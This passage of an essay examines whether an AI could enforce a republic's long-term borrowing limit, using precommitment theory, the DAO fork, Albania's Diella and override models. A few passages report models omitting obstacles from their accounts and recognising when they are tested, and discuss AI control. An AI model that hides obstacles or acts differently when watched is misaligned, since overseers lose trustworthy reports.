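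Nobody broke the law. The brake stopped a government with a bare majority, but not the two thirds who agreed that circumstances had changed, and it did not prevent them from using the old parliament to avoid the new one. A rule like the republic's, which requires two parliaments to approve a change with an election between them, would have blocked this. Germany might not have been better off, since many of the brake's former defenders thought the country urgently needed to rearm.

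The legal scholar Oren Perez gives a longer list of weaknesses in *Extra-Constitutional Commitment Mechanisms* (2022). He argues that entrenching a rule uses up scarce political capital, cannot guarantee that the rule won't be changed later, does little about problems that cross borders, and may not suit digital risks. He therefore looks for ways to commit future governments from outside the constitution to dealing with dangers such as climate change and asteroid strikes, where one generation may refuse to make sacrifices if it expects the next to abandon the effort.

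### Could an AI hold the key?

An AI has no career to protect, so at first it looks like the outsider that Elster could not find. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that people could use AI agents to make credible commitments. An agent could act on conditions too complex for an ordinary contract, and other parties could in principle read its code or test it on sample cases before relying on it.

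How an AI would hold the republic to its borrowing limit depends on what the AI controls. If it only publishes a figure, parliament can ignore it. A stronger arrangement would require the AI's digital signature on every bond the debt office sells, and the AI would sign nothing above the limit. Parliament could still order the office to sell bonds without the signature, or have technicians install a different program. Whether that worked would depend on whether officials obeyed, the courts upheld the sale and anyone bought the bonds. The AI would make a breach too obvious for officials to overlook quietly, but people would still decide whether the limit held.

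The republic could put the computers in another country, beyond the reach of its own police. Control of the computers would then lie outside the republic, but with the foreign state or company that controls the building. That state or company would be in a position like the International Monetary Fund's, but without the Fund's treaty or member governments.

Hammond and colleagues note that a commitment made through an AI may be credible only to the extent that a human cannot intervene, which gives people a reason to remove humans from the process. One of their examples predates modern AI. The Soviet Union built an automated system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to guarantee a nuclear launch if an attack incapacitated its leaders. Because nobody could easily call off the launch, the threat was both more believable and more dangerous.

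Another of their examples suggests that a machine might also bind people through their trust in it. In 2003 an automated American missile defence system in Iraq shot down a British plane, killing both crew members. Its operators had one minute to override the system, and chose to trust it. The republic's parliament might likewise keep every legal power to reject the AI's figure but, after ten years of sensible figures, lose the confidence to do so. The limit would then last, though no one would have voted to be bound in that way.

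### People who must decide in advance

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews several experiments on whether people choose differently when they act through a program. In bargaining games, people who acted through a programmed agent treated the other side more fairly.

An experiment by Elias Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2022) comes closest to the republic's problem. Six players each started with 40 units of money and could put 0, 2 or 4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached 120 units, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, they had a 90 per cent chance of losing it all. In some groups, the players made their own decisions round by round. In others, each player chose a ready-made agent or programmed one, and it played the whole game for her. The groups that delegated reached the target significantly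 more often.

Han and colleagues interpret delegation here as a form of commitment. A player who sees others hold back in round three can't retaliate in round four, because her agent is already playing. But when players in a later experiment could revise their programs between games, they still aimed for the target and reacted less to an early failure than people who played in person. So part of the benefit may come from having to plan the whole game in advance, which a parliament could also do by setting its borrowing plans several years ahead.

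The experiments also had unwelcome results. Players' earnings were very unequal, and most players said afterwards that they would rather play for themselves. Delegation also made cheating easier. Nils Köbis and colleagues (2025) paid people more for reporting higher rolls of a die. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, and roughly 75 per cent when they wrote explicit rules for a machine to report them. When they only had to set the machine's goal, on a scale from accuracy to profit, at most about 16 per cent stayed honest. They could get the dishonest result without asking for it in words. A parliament that gives an AI a goal for the public debt might likewise let it force cuts that no member would have proposed.

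These results provide little evidence about whether an AI could hold a people to its commitments. Each player bound only herself, and she could not change her agent because the experimenters ran the software. A society has no such outside party to keep its agent beyond its control.

### The code that a community reversed

In 2016 a group of people tried to create a set of rules that no one could change. They used smart contracts, which are programs that automatically carry out an agreement's terms on a blockchain, a ledger kept jointly by many computers. *Smart Contracts Barter and Contract Law Theory* (Bushansky, 2026) quotes Kevin Werbach and Nicolas Cornell, who say these contracts are distinctive because they make enforcement "unavoidable".

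The DAO (decentralised autonomous organisation) was an investment fund that consisted of such a program on the Ethereum blockchain. It had no directors. Under its terms, the code took precedence over any written explanation of it. By the end of May 2016, investors had put in about $150 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency.

On 17 June someone found that the program paid out a withdrawal before updating the account's balance. By repeating the request before the update, the attacker took about 3.6 million ether, then worth about $50 million. One could argue that this was not theft, since the code permitted it and the investors had agreed to be bound by the code.

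The same code prevented the attacker from moving the money for about four weeks. During that time Ethereum's developers wrote a new version of the ledger's software to move the money to an account from which investors could reclaim it. In an online poll that counted votes by ether held, 87 per cent favoured the change, though the voters held only about a twentieth of all ether. On 20 July most of the people who ran the ledger switched to the new version. A minority objected that this defeated the purpose of a blockchain and kept running the old ledger, which still exists as Ethereum Classic.

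The reversal happened because most people stopped running the version of the ledger on which the attacker had the money, even though the program kept working as written. A machine's enforcement is unavoidable only while enough people treat its output as binding. People could avoid enforcement by the republic's AI in the same way if officials and lenders agreed to accept another system's signature.

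The people who disagreed in 2016 could keep their own ledger, but the republic's citizens share one treasury, so whichever side loses a dispute over the AI will have to live with the result.

### Institutions that might never drift

Everything that has held a people to its constitution so far has depended on people who could change their minds. In *AGI and lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do, could end this dependence. They claim that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed statement of almost any set of values, and to build institutions that would competently pursue those values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

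Human institutions drift, they argue, because founders die, their successors want other things, and later readers disagree about what the founding text meant. An AI's goals could be stored as data and copied to many places. If each copy had a one in 1,000 chance of picking up a particular error in a given year, the chance that two out of three independent copies had it would be about three in a million, and comparing the copies would show which one to repair. If a new situation raised doubts about what the founders had wanted, officials could run the original system and ask it. The officials could also be copies of that system, so there would be no new generation with its own ideas.

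The argument assumes that someone builds AGI, that its makers can give it the goals they intend, and that the institution can defeat any rival. The authors imagine this last condition might be met if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up the institution and let it defend itself. Riedel's definition of lock-in, as *What is lock-in* reports it, similarly assumes a world with a single highest decision-maker whose values do not change. The argument is mostly that such institutions are possible, not that they are likely. An earlier blog post, Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, relied on the same idea and admitted that its treatment was "pretty hand-wavy".

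Exact copying is the best-supported part of the argument, because computers already store data with very few errors. But the republic needs its limit to last 20 years, not a million, and a written formula can survive that long without much help. The republic would need the other part, the power to defeat rivals, and a system that checks bond sales lacks that power. To get it, the AI would have to control the police or the army, or the state would have to depend on it so heavily that nobody dared switch it off. The argument therefore answers Elster's doubt only for a people that puts its AI in charge of far more than a borrowing limit.

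### Albania's AI minister

The best-known attempt to give an AI public office is much more modest. In September 2025 Edi Rama, Albania's prime minister, presented a system named Diella as the cabinet member overseeing all public procurement. He promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption", as Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reported. Corruption was a real problem in Albania. Brojka (2026), in *AI in public Procurement*, cites figures showing that prosecutors had charged 30 former high officials in corruption-related cases and courts had convicted ten officials.

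Giving contracts to a machine that takes no bribes sounds like self-binding by ministers who cannot trust themselves with them, but Diella gained no obvious new source of independence with its new title. It began as an assistant on the government's website, where it guided people through public services. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026) reports that a state agency built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the German broadcaster DW, Rama is directly responsible for it.

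On 18 September 2025, Diella appeared on the screens in parliament as a figure in traditional costume and declared, "I may not be human, but I am constitutional." Opposition members banged on their desks, and the session ended after 25 minutes. They boycotted the vote on the cabinet's programme, which passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament (Fortune, 2025). Changing or removing Diella does not require a special majority. The prime minister, who is responsible for it, can presumably have it altered or withdrawn, so it cannot hold him to a commitment he no longer wants to keep.

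What Diella decides is much less clear than what Rama promised. In April 2026 Hasanaliaj, in *Albania's AI Turn* (2026), was still asking who is in charge when algorithms shape the state's decisions. By September the agency that developed Diella was under investigation over an alleged scheme to rig tenders, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). The actor whose face and voice the avatar uses has also taken the government to court. According to DW, she had signed a one-year contract for the website assistant and says nobody told her about the cabinet post. Rama still defended the project on 25 September 2026, telling the United Nations General Assembly that his government had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, as Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reported.

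Diella might still do some good, for example by flagging suspicious bids. But if the government can switch it off or rewrite its instructions, Diella binds the firms that bid for contracts and the officials who handle them, but not the prime minister.

### When the knots hold

Elster's doubt about enforcement is usually treated as a criticism, since a promise that a people can break is worth less to lenders. But weak enforcement also protects people whom a rule binds against their will. As many as 66 in every 100 voters might want to end the borrowing limit and still be too few to repeal it legally, even though most of them had never supported it. If people enforced the limit, so large a majority would probably get some of what it wanted. Officials would find ways to spend that did not count as borrowing, judges would read the law generously, and ministers would set up special funds, as Germany's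 did. These workarounds are untidy and sometimes dishonest, but they tend to weaken a rule as it loses support.

An AI that controlled bond sales and that nobody could bypass would end all this. The remaining 34 would get their way until year 20, however large or angry the majority became, and lenders would welcome that. Law calls the general danger overcommitment, where a state gains the ability to make promises by restricting itself more than the promises require. If Seip is right that politicians mostly try to bind others, such an AI would also be a better tool for doing so than any they have had. The American framers who wanted to protect property from later majorities had to rely on judges, who lived among those majorities and might come to agree with them.

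The better an AI enforces a rule, the more it matters who adopted the rule and whom it binds. A republic could reasonably let a 51 per cent majority adopt a limit that later parliaments could weaken. If the limit will hold against everyone, its supporters should need at least as large a majority to impose it as opponents will need to remove it.

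## Whether the AI carries out instructions or judges for itself

The figure the AI picks each year matters more when the borrowing limit is harder to evade. Ulysses' crew had no such choice to make, only an order to keep him tied until the ship had passed the island, and anyone on deck could see whether they were obeying it. Jeremy Waldron, who denied that choosing a procedure is precommitment, thinks the comparison fails because constitutions differ from this case in two ways. Kis accepts both differences but argues that a people can still bind itself, and his reply is general enough to cover an AI.

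### Waldron's two objections

The objection from disagreement is that a divided public is unlike Ulysses, who is one man and will agree, once the song has faded, that he was out of his mind at the mast. Suppose that 51 per cent of the republic's voters want the AI's limit at the start, and 55 per cent want to be rid of it in year six. On Waldron's view, opinion has only shifted. People disagree about public debt in good faith, and they do so for decades. He sees no reason to treat the founding majority as the true voice of the community and the later one as mad, or to prefer the majority on a court to the majority in a parliament. The public does sometimes panic, but panics pass, and Waldron thinks a compulsory delay would deal with them while leaving the decision to an ordinary majority.

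Elster also denies that any group can claim to be the sober one, partly because he distrusts the people who make the claim. Waldron's objection holds even if everyone is honest and public-spirited. Consani points out that theories of precommitment conveniently assume that the people who set up a restriction are always sane and that the people who try to change it have always lost their sanity. If both majorities are sane, Pelc's question about which Ulysses the shipmates should trust has no answer.

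The objection from independent judgment concerns Ulysses's crew, who only carry out his order. Consani reports that Waldron grants that an outside body applying a precise instruction likewise carries out the will of the people who gave it. But constitutions use phrases such as "cruel punishment", which two honest judges can read differently. Someone then has to decide what the phrase means, and everyone else has to live with that person's opinion. If Ulysses had told his men to do whatever was best for the voyage, and they had kept him tied up for a week because they thought he steered badly, he would have been under their command. A law requiring an AI to keep public debt "sustainable" is much closer to that open-ended order than to the one Ulysses gives in Homer.

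### What remains of the story without the Sirens

Kis points out that the same two objections would condemn parliaments. Representatives are a tiny fraction of the citizens, who may well disagree with most of their decisions. They also vote according to their own convictions and take no orders from the electorate. Rousseau concluded that a people with representatives has put itself into servitude. Waldron rejects that conclusion because he regards lawmaking by an elected assembly as a form of self-government. He therefore needs to explain how a people can control a body that thinks for itself, and his explanation might also apply to judges. Consani notes that Waldron admits his theory lacks an adequate account of representation.

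To find that method of control, Kis reduces the Ulysses story to what he calls its skeleton. Someone has a plan that will take time, so his later acts must fit his earlier ones, but something stands in the way. Some of the decisions he might make are better than others, and he identifies with the better ones, so he sets up an arrangement that lets them prevail. A separate agent operates the arrangement, which puts his control over his own actions at risk, so he needs some way to keep that agent in check. The madness and the exact orders are details Homer added to this skeleton, and Kis thinks a people can replace them.

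He replaces the cognitive asymmetry between a clear-headed self and a clouded one with an epistemic asymmetry between procedures, some of which are more likely than others to reach correct decisions. A people has trouble deciding correctly because its members have conflicting interests and disagree about whose should count most, and the argument does not require their judgment to be clouded at any point. Ulysses ruled out one act, swimming to the island, whereas a people that commits itself to the better procedure rules out mistakes that a worse one would have let through, even though it could not list them in advance.

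But people who disagree about which decisions are correct will presumably disagree about which procedure produces them. Kis answers that some evidence about procedures does not depend on their results. We don't need to know whether a defendant is guilty to tell that a trial in which both sides call witnesses is better than one in which only the prosecution does.

Kis's main example is the choice between referendums and parliaments. A theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet seems to favour referendums. If each voter has a 55 per cent chance of picking the better of two options, and they all vote independently, the majority will be right about 84 per cent of the time among 101 voters and more than 99.9 per cent of the time among 1,001. Kis objects that the chance will not stay at 55 per cent as the electorate grows. Each vote matters less in a larger electorate, so voters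 have less reason to study the question, and ignorant voters may share the same misconception. If each voter's chance falls to 45 per cent, the majority among 1,001 voters will be wrong more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

Members of parliament, by contrast, are professional politicians. They can hire experts with public money, each has a realistic chance of affecting the result, and they need votes from people unlike themselves. This suggests that a parliament will decide better than a referendum, whatever one thinks of any particular law. Using the best available procedure also gives the losing side a reason to accept defeat, because it is evidence that the others are trying to treat them fairly. If the majority refused a better available procedure, a losing citizen may reasonably suspect that they prefer the worse one because its mistakes suit them.

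### Control after the fact

This deals with disagreement, but it strengthens the objection from independent judgment. If representatives decide well because they are better placed to judge, ordering them how to vote would defeat the purpose. Suppose a citizen votes for a party because it promises a railway, but after the election its members honestly conclude that the railway would be a mistake and block it. She has helped elect the people who blocked the railway, and she has no power to hold them to their promise.

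An exact order binds the person who receives it before they act. In Kis's account, citizens' control is also binding, but it comes after the decision. Citizens leave the decider free to judge, then either remove the decider or overrule the decision. With parliaments they mostly use removal, because elections are held regularly and need no extra procedures. Elections do not repeal any law, but the prospect of losing the next one keeps members attentive to what voters want.

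That attentiveness has a drawback, which leads Kis from parliaments to courts. Members who know that their voters are mistaken may go along with them anyway, sometimes for the decent reason that the rival party would do more harm. Kis can tolerate this in most matters of policy, but not where it makes someone lose her standing as an equal. Judges whom nobody can vote out have no such motive, and they must hear individuals whom a parliament could ignore. The power to remove judges would destroy this advantage, so parliament has to control them by overruling their decisions. It can do so by amending the constitution, which should be difficult but possible for a broad and lasting coalition. Short of that, it can revise the law to meet the judges' objections and pass it again, and this may happen several times before either side gives way. Kis thinks such weak control is enough because judges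 have so little initiative. They wait for someone to challenge an existing law, and they can strike it down only if it violates the constitution.

He also mentions that elected officials appoint the judges, so the judges' authority has a democratic origin. A similar origin would do very little to make an AI's authority democratic. González-Ricoy (2013), in *A Twofold Account of the Democratic Status of Constitutional Rights*, quotes Waldron's remark that if a people voted to experiment with dictatorship, there might be democratic reasons to let them, but the vote would not make the dictatorship democratic. The same applies to the republic's vote to adopt the AI, so democratic control has to come from what citizens can do after that vote.

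### Whether an AI would be more likely to be right

Kis's model does not require the decider to be human. An AI could fill the role if it were more likely to decide well than the feasible alternatives and if citizens could control it. One alternative is a parliament advised by the same AI. That parliament can learn everything the AI is able to tell it, so the AI would decide better only where members ignored or misunderstood good advice, or knew better but voted otherwise because they feared the next election. Members surely do this at times. But Kis says that occasional policy mistakes need not trouble us morally unless the total loss is very great, and a borrowing limit is a matter of policy. Anyone using his argument for an AI must therefore show that the loss from excessive borrowing is that great.

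In some fields, people can check an AI's work without trusting the AI. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The proof, which he found with Claude, the company's AI, is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities reported in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Lean users certified it as correct the next day. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside the company, confirmed the result with further computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), without having to trust Claude or Anthropic. Anyone who relies on such a check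 must still agree that the theorem at the top of the file is the one Riemann proposed, but mathematicians had settled what the hypothesis meant long before it was proved.

A budget doesn't start from an agreed statement of this kind. A machine can check that the figures add up and that the limit follows from a given growth forecast, but not whether the growth will happen or whether avoiding another percentage point of unemployment is worth a larger debt. Citizens who disagree about the limit mostly disagree about the forecast and this trade-off.

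A track record would help with the forecasts, but it would build slowly because the AI sets only 20 limits in 20 years. Suppose hindsight shows that 14 of them were about right, and that a committee of economists would usually have got 12 right. An AI no better than the committee would score 14 or more by luck about one time in four. Testing the AI on past decades would supply more cases, but a model that has read about the banking crisis of 2008 could seem to foresee it when tested on 2007. Polling 1,001 copies of the AI would not help much either, because Condorcet's result depends on voters making mistakes independently, and copies tend to make the same ones.

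Still, an AI could earn trust as a forecaster in a way that Kis would recognise. It could publish thousands of smaller predictions, such as monthly tax receipts, and people of every party could score them against what happened. But the scores couldn't show whether it was right about how much unemployment to accept for the sake of a smaller debt. A citizen who gives jobs more weight than the AI does has no reason to think its judgment on that question is better than hers, however well it forecasts. The republic would therefore do well to leave the forecasts to the AI and write the trade-off into the law.

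### A rule that is too long to write

Elster's account of monetary policy shows why it is hard for a legislature to avoid the problem of independent judgment by writing better instructions. A simple rule, such as zero growth in the money supply, is easy to check but cannot adjust to events, and a rule for every contingency would be too complex to write. Framers who leave the decision to an independent central bank can still influence how it will use its discretion. In a country with both a president and a cabinet, for example, they can let the president appoint the bank's board, assuming that a president's nominees will put stable prices ahead of jobs. But Elster does not want framers to influence the board so much that it merely carries out a policy fixed in advance.

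An AI seems to offer a solution, because it can write very long rules. Suppose the right limit depends on ten conditions, such as unemployment, interest rates and the price of imported energy, and the law distinguishes five levels of each. That makes 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. No committee could draft that many clauses, but an AI could probably set a limit for every combination in a short time. Parliament could enact the resulting table, and the law would then determine the limit as mechanically as a one-line formula would.

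But at a minute per entry, one official would need about 80 years of full-time work to read the table. If members checked 300 entries at random and agreed with all of them, they could be about 95 per cent confident that they would object to no more than 1 per cent of the table, but that could still be nearly 98,000 entries. Those entries may well be for rare combinations, such as high unemployment with very high interest rates, where the limit matters most.

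If a law makes an AI itself the rule but nobody can foresee the AI's outputs, discretion moves back to the time of its training and stays with the people who trained it. Suppose the law says "the limit is whatever this model calculates." If nobody changes the model, and it always gives the same output for the same data, the law has fixed every future limit on the day it passes, and formally no discretion remains. But a fixed rule carries out lawmakers' will only if they know what it will do. Ulysses's crew carried out his will because he knew how they would act. If he had told them to obey a stranger's sealed order, they might have followed exact instructions to the letter, but he would not have known what he had ordered.

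This problem gets worse over time. A table that covers ten conditions doesn't cover an eleventh, but a model will still produce a figure in an unprecedented situation by extending what it learned from other cases. An official who did this would be using her judgment. Models are also improving so fast that few people would want one from 2026 to set the limit in 2046, but replacing the model replaces the rule. Whoever approves the new version is then making a decision about borrowing, possibly a large one, even though it looks like a software update.

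But a central banker's judgment is also hard to examine. Nobody can rerun a governor's decision from last March with unemployment a point higher. People can do that with an AI, as many times as they like, before they give it any authority. They could publish its answers to several thousand imagined recessions for the parties to debate, and the law could then require any new version to give similar answers or explain the difference. This would make the AI's discretion easier to examine than a person's. The complex rule that Elster thought impossible becomes partly possible, to the extent that members of parliament have examined what it implies and accepted it. They should state in the law that beyond this they are relying on the AI's judgment.

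### What would keep the AI in check

If the AI keeps some discretion, Kis's model requires control after the fact. The threat of removal works on members of parliament because they want to keep their seats. It wouldn't work on an AI that doesn't care about keeping its post, and an AI that did care would be a much more serious problem. The threat would still work on the company that supplies the AI, but a company anxious to keep its contract has a reason to please voters in the short run. Kis turned from parliaments to courts because of this same weakness. Removal is still useful for getting rid of a bad system. Elster similarly suggests a constitutional clause that would let a supermajority in the legislature dismiss a central bank board that turns out to be disastrously rigid.

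Overruling suits an AI better, since parliament can correct one bad figure without throwing out a system that usually works. Under the republic's law, two parliaments can end the whole arrangement by two-thirds votes, but no majority can change a single year's limit. Kis's account of the exchange between courts and parliaments suggests a mild addition. A simple majority could return the figure once a year with written reasons, and the AI would have to reply in public and either revise the figure or keep it. Lenders would lose little, because parliament could not force a change. Members might learn which arguments tend to make the AI revise its figure, so somebody would need to check for revisions made without good cause.

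People can correct an AI after the fact only if they know what it did, and current models do not always tell them. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its two new models scored about the same as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most tests of alignment, which measure how well a model keeps to what people intend. The new models took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Added instructions in OpenAI's coding tool substantially reduced these omissions. If the republic's AI could not open the file of corporate tax receipts and estimated the total without saying so, parliament would have no reason to question the figure. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, according to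 the system card that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026). That makes good behaviour in a trial period weaker evidence of good behaviour afterwards.

METR, a group that evaluates AI models, examined a larger danger in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims that nobody intended. METR's best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". A catastrophe is very different from a slanted borrowing figure, but a republic choosing an AI for 20 years would want a reason for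 trust other than limited capabilities, since that reason won't last as the models grow more capable.

### The three versions compared

The objection from independent judgment mostly disappears when the AI applies a fixed formula. If the law allows borrowing of 2 per cent of national income, plus half a point for each point of unemployment above 5 per cent, then unemployment of 7 per cent gives a limit of 3 per cent, and any newspaper can check the result. But a formula can involve more judgment than it seems to. Germany's debt brake adjusts for how far the economy is from its normal level, which nobody can observe. Economists have to estimate it, and they often revise their estimates later. A careful law would specify which statistics count and as of what date.

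But even if the formula is exact, a majority in year six may understand it perfectly and still think it foolish. Kis would answer that the formula decides better than yearly votes do. The evidence for this would concern the formula, because the AI would only do the arithmetic.

In the second version, the law sets a goal that the debt should not outgrow the economy over 20 years, and the AI chooses each year's limit. Suppose the debt equals 60 per cent of national income, and income grows by 4 per cent a year in money terms. The state can then borrow about 2.4 per cent of income a year without the debt rising as a share of income. If growth is only 3 per cent, it can borrow 1.8 per cent. So the limit depends heavily on a forecast of growth, which an AI might make well and citizens could learn to trust.

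The goal also leaves open when to borrow. Ignoring growth in income for simplicity, the AI could allow 2.4 per cent every year, or reach the same total with 4.4 per cent in five bad years and about 1.7 per cent in the other 15. In a recession, the even path would mean dismissing nurses and builders whom the uneven path would keep in work, but the uneven path would leave later taxpayers less room to borrow. Both paths obey the instruction, so it doesn't settle which one the AI should take. Waldron's objection applies in full here, and the republic's present law offers no good answer to it. The law could meet the objection if parliament wrote the trade-off between jobs and debt into it, examined the AI's answers to imagined recessions before adopting the AI, and could contest a single year's figure afterwards. These changes are attractive partly because they would also leave the AI much less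 to decide.

People would disagree most about the decisions of an AI with authority over the whole budget, and they would have the least evidence for settling those disagreements. Someone who thinks it spends too much on the army and too little on schools could not test that view by scoring a forecast or checking a proof. Kis could accept weak control over judges because they wait for complaints and deal with a small part of the law, whereas this AI would initiate decisions every year in every department. Consani quotes Waldron's comparison of government to a vehicle: whoever controls it determines where it goes as well as where it does not go. A people that could dismiss the AI only after years of effort could replace it but would not decide where the government goes. Restoring that control would require letting parliament overrule the AI on any item by an ordinary vote, so the AI would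 draft budgets and parliament would still decide them.

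## When the binding may be broken, and who decides

A borrowing limit restrains nobody if parliament can drop it at will, but it may ruin the country in a war or a banking collapse if it can never be dropped. The second danger is greater under the republic's law, because no majority, however large, can raise the limit this month.

A sensible person may refuse to be bound because they might later have a good reason to be released. Elster mentions a scheme in Norway that let people with drug problems commit themselves to three weeks in hospital, with no right to leave early. Someone who feared a crisis at work might turn it down because the staff would ignore even a truthful plea for release.

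### Mason and the paper money

The delegates at Philadelphia faced this difficulty on 16 August 1787, when Gouverneur Morris moved to delete Congress's power to "emit bills on the credit of the United States", which meant printing paper money. According to Madison's notes for *Thursday, August 16*, George Mason of Virginia had "a mortal hatred to paper money" but would not tie the legislature's hands, since he could not foresee every emergency. He observed that Americans could not have fought the recent war under such a ban. James Wilson of Pennsylvania supported the deletion, arguing that as long as Congress could resort to paper, it would find other money harder to raise.

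The delegates voted nine states to two to delete the power but, as Nathaniel Gorham had suggested, put no ban in its place. Madison accepted this because he thought the government could still use public notes where that was safe. The emergency, which nobody in 1787 could have described in a clause, came 75 years later in the Civil War, when Congress issued paper notes that creditors had to accept.

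In 1946, Italy's parliament similarly declined to write a stable currency into the constitution, partly so that the government would be free to act in wartime. Elster adds that emergency powers may not be enough, because a sudden economic shock can make a rigid policy disastrous for jobs without counting as a legal emergency. So a list of permitted exceptions will probably omit the one that turns out to be needed.

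### Putting a price on an override

In 1992 the political economist Susanne Lohmann proposed a way to allow exceptions without listing them in advance. The government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does, as in Rogoff's scheme, but keeps the power to override her. Using that power carries a fixed penalty, such as a damaging public row. In an ordinary year the penalty would outweigh the gain from an override, so the banker decides. After a very large shock, the gain would outweigh the penalty. The banker can foresee this and gives way just enough to keep the government from stepping in.

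Suppose that in the republic, following the AI's figure under a shock of size s causes a loss of s²/2, and overriding it causes a loss of 8. The two losses are equal at a shock of 4, so parliament overrides the figure only when the shock is larger than that. It would accept the loss of 4.5 from a shock of 3, but not the loss of 12.5 from a shock of 5. An AI that behaved like Lohmann's banker would respond to the shock of 5 by loosening its figure until following it caused a loss of no more than 8. Parliament would then have no reason to override, so the power to override can have a large effect even if parliament never uses it.

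Suppose also that over 20 years the republic has 14 shocks of size 1, five of size 3 and one of size 5. Obeying the limit every time costs 42 in total, and overriding it once, for the largest shock, reduces this to 37.5. With no limit, parliament could respond fully to every shock, but it would lose 60 if distrustful lenders charged it an extra 3 a year. The override gives the best result here, provided that lenders charge less than about 0.22 a year for the risk that parliament will use it. It saves much more if the worst shock is 10 instead of 5, because obeying during that shock would cost 50 and overriding would still cost 8.

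Mihov and Sibert (2002) point out in *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees* that Lohmann's strongest results need a government that can choose both the banker's preferences and the exact cost of overriding her. They consider this implausible. In the example, a cost of 4 would lead to six overrides in 20 years, and a cost of 13 would lead to none. The cost also depends on who is in power, since a prime minister with a landslide majority can survive a row that would bring down a weak coalition. In a later article, Lohmann observes that some scholars in effect treat the political cost of an override as infinite and others treat it as zero, while politicians actually meddle with some institutions some of the time.

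An override that is easy to use may even cause the crisis it was meant for. If lenders expect parliament to use it after a shock of 3, they will demand more interest. If that adds 4 to the cost of obeying, the total rises to 8.5, and parliament now has good reason to use the override, as the lenders feared.

Written conditions for an override have a different weakness. British law lets the Treasury give the Bank of England instructions on monetary policy in "extreme economic circumstances", and Mihov and Sibert doubt that people will agree on what those are. An opportunistic government could claim that a mild recession qualifies. But an instruction lapses after 28 days unless both houses of Parliament approve it, and after three months even if they do. The Treasury did not use the power in the 2008 banking crisis or the pandemic.

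Mihov and Sibert prefer a committee that needs no override, which they model as two members with overlapping terms. Some members always vote for zero inflation and others would like to inflate, but outsiders cannot tell which kind a member is. A new member who would like to inflate votes for zero inflation at first to build a reputation, unless a shock is so large that responding at once is worth more than the reputation. The committee is therefore strict in ordinary years and more flexible in extreme ones. This would be a bad model for an AI, because it works only if members hide what they want. A republic that found its AI acting strict to build a reputation should replace it.

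### A ceiling with freedom below it

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, ask more generally which options someone should remove in advance if she expects to be tempted but also to learn something useful before she chooses. This is difficult because only she will know how great her need is. If others could verify it, she could sign a contract that released the right amount in each case.

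Suppose a woman has 100 to divide between this year and next. θ measures how much she needs money this year, and any value from 0.5 to 1.5 is equally likely. If her satisfaction grows with the logarithm of what she spends, her earlier self wants her to spend a share θ/(θ + 1) this year. When the time comes, she gives next year a weight β of 0.8 and spends a share θ/(θ + β). If θ is 1, she spends about 56 instead of the 50 her earlier self wanted. If θ is 1.5, she spends about 65, although her earlier self would never approve of more than 60.

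Even her greatest possible need would not justify spending more than 60, so her earlier self loses nothing by requiring her to save at least 40. The best minimum is slightly higher, about 44. It leaves her slightly too little to spend when her need is greatest, but restrains her the rest of the time. Amador and colleagues show that the best arrangement always includes a minimum of this kind, and needs nothing else under a condition on how needs are distributed.

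Ambrus and Egorov, in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, correct two of the paper's results. They show that the best arrangement may include "money-burning", a deliberate waste of resources, even when the need is greatest. For instance, the woman might be allowed to spend more if she also paid a fine that benefited nobody. This resembles Lohmann's costly override, though they reach it through a different argument.

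Amador and colleagues also apply their argument to a government that values public spending more than its citizens do, where the minimum becomes a cap on spending. Halac and Yared extend it to shocks that persist, since a country in recession one year is often in recession the next. In their model, the best rule relaxes after a bad shock and tightens again after a good one.

These results support the form of the republic's limit, which is already a ceiling, but they give less support to the AI's discretion. Where only ministers can know how much the country needs to borrow, a fixed ceiling may be the best option. An AI would improve on it if it could verify the need in a way that everyone accepted. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) describes a similar arrangement in world trade. Governments set tariffs as they please below an agreed cap, but to go above it they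 must show that circumstances justify it. The republic's parliament could likewise borrow freely up to 3 per cent of national income, and go higher only when the AI confirmed from published figures that, for example, unemployment had risen by two points in a year. The AI would measure the recession, and parliament would still decide how to respond.

### Four exits from the borrowing limit

Many exits from the limit are possible, and they cope differently with the events a republic might meet in 20 years.

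| Exit | Banking collapse that needs money within days | Spending spree before an election | Lasting change of opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority after a three-month delay | Too slow | Stops it if members start late | Lets it through |
| Two-thirds vote at once | Works unless a third of members refuse | Stops it unless the main parties collude | Stops it until two thirds agree |
| Simple majority at once, for one year, with published reasons | Works | Stops it only if voters punish a bad excuse | Lets it through a year at a time |
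| Expiry after five years unless a majority renews | No help | No help | Lets it through at the next renewal |

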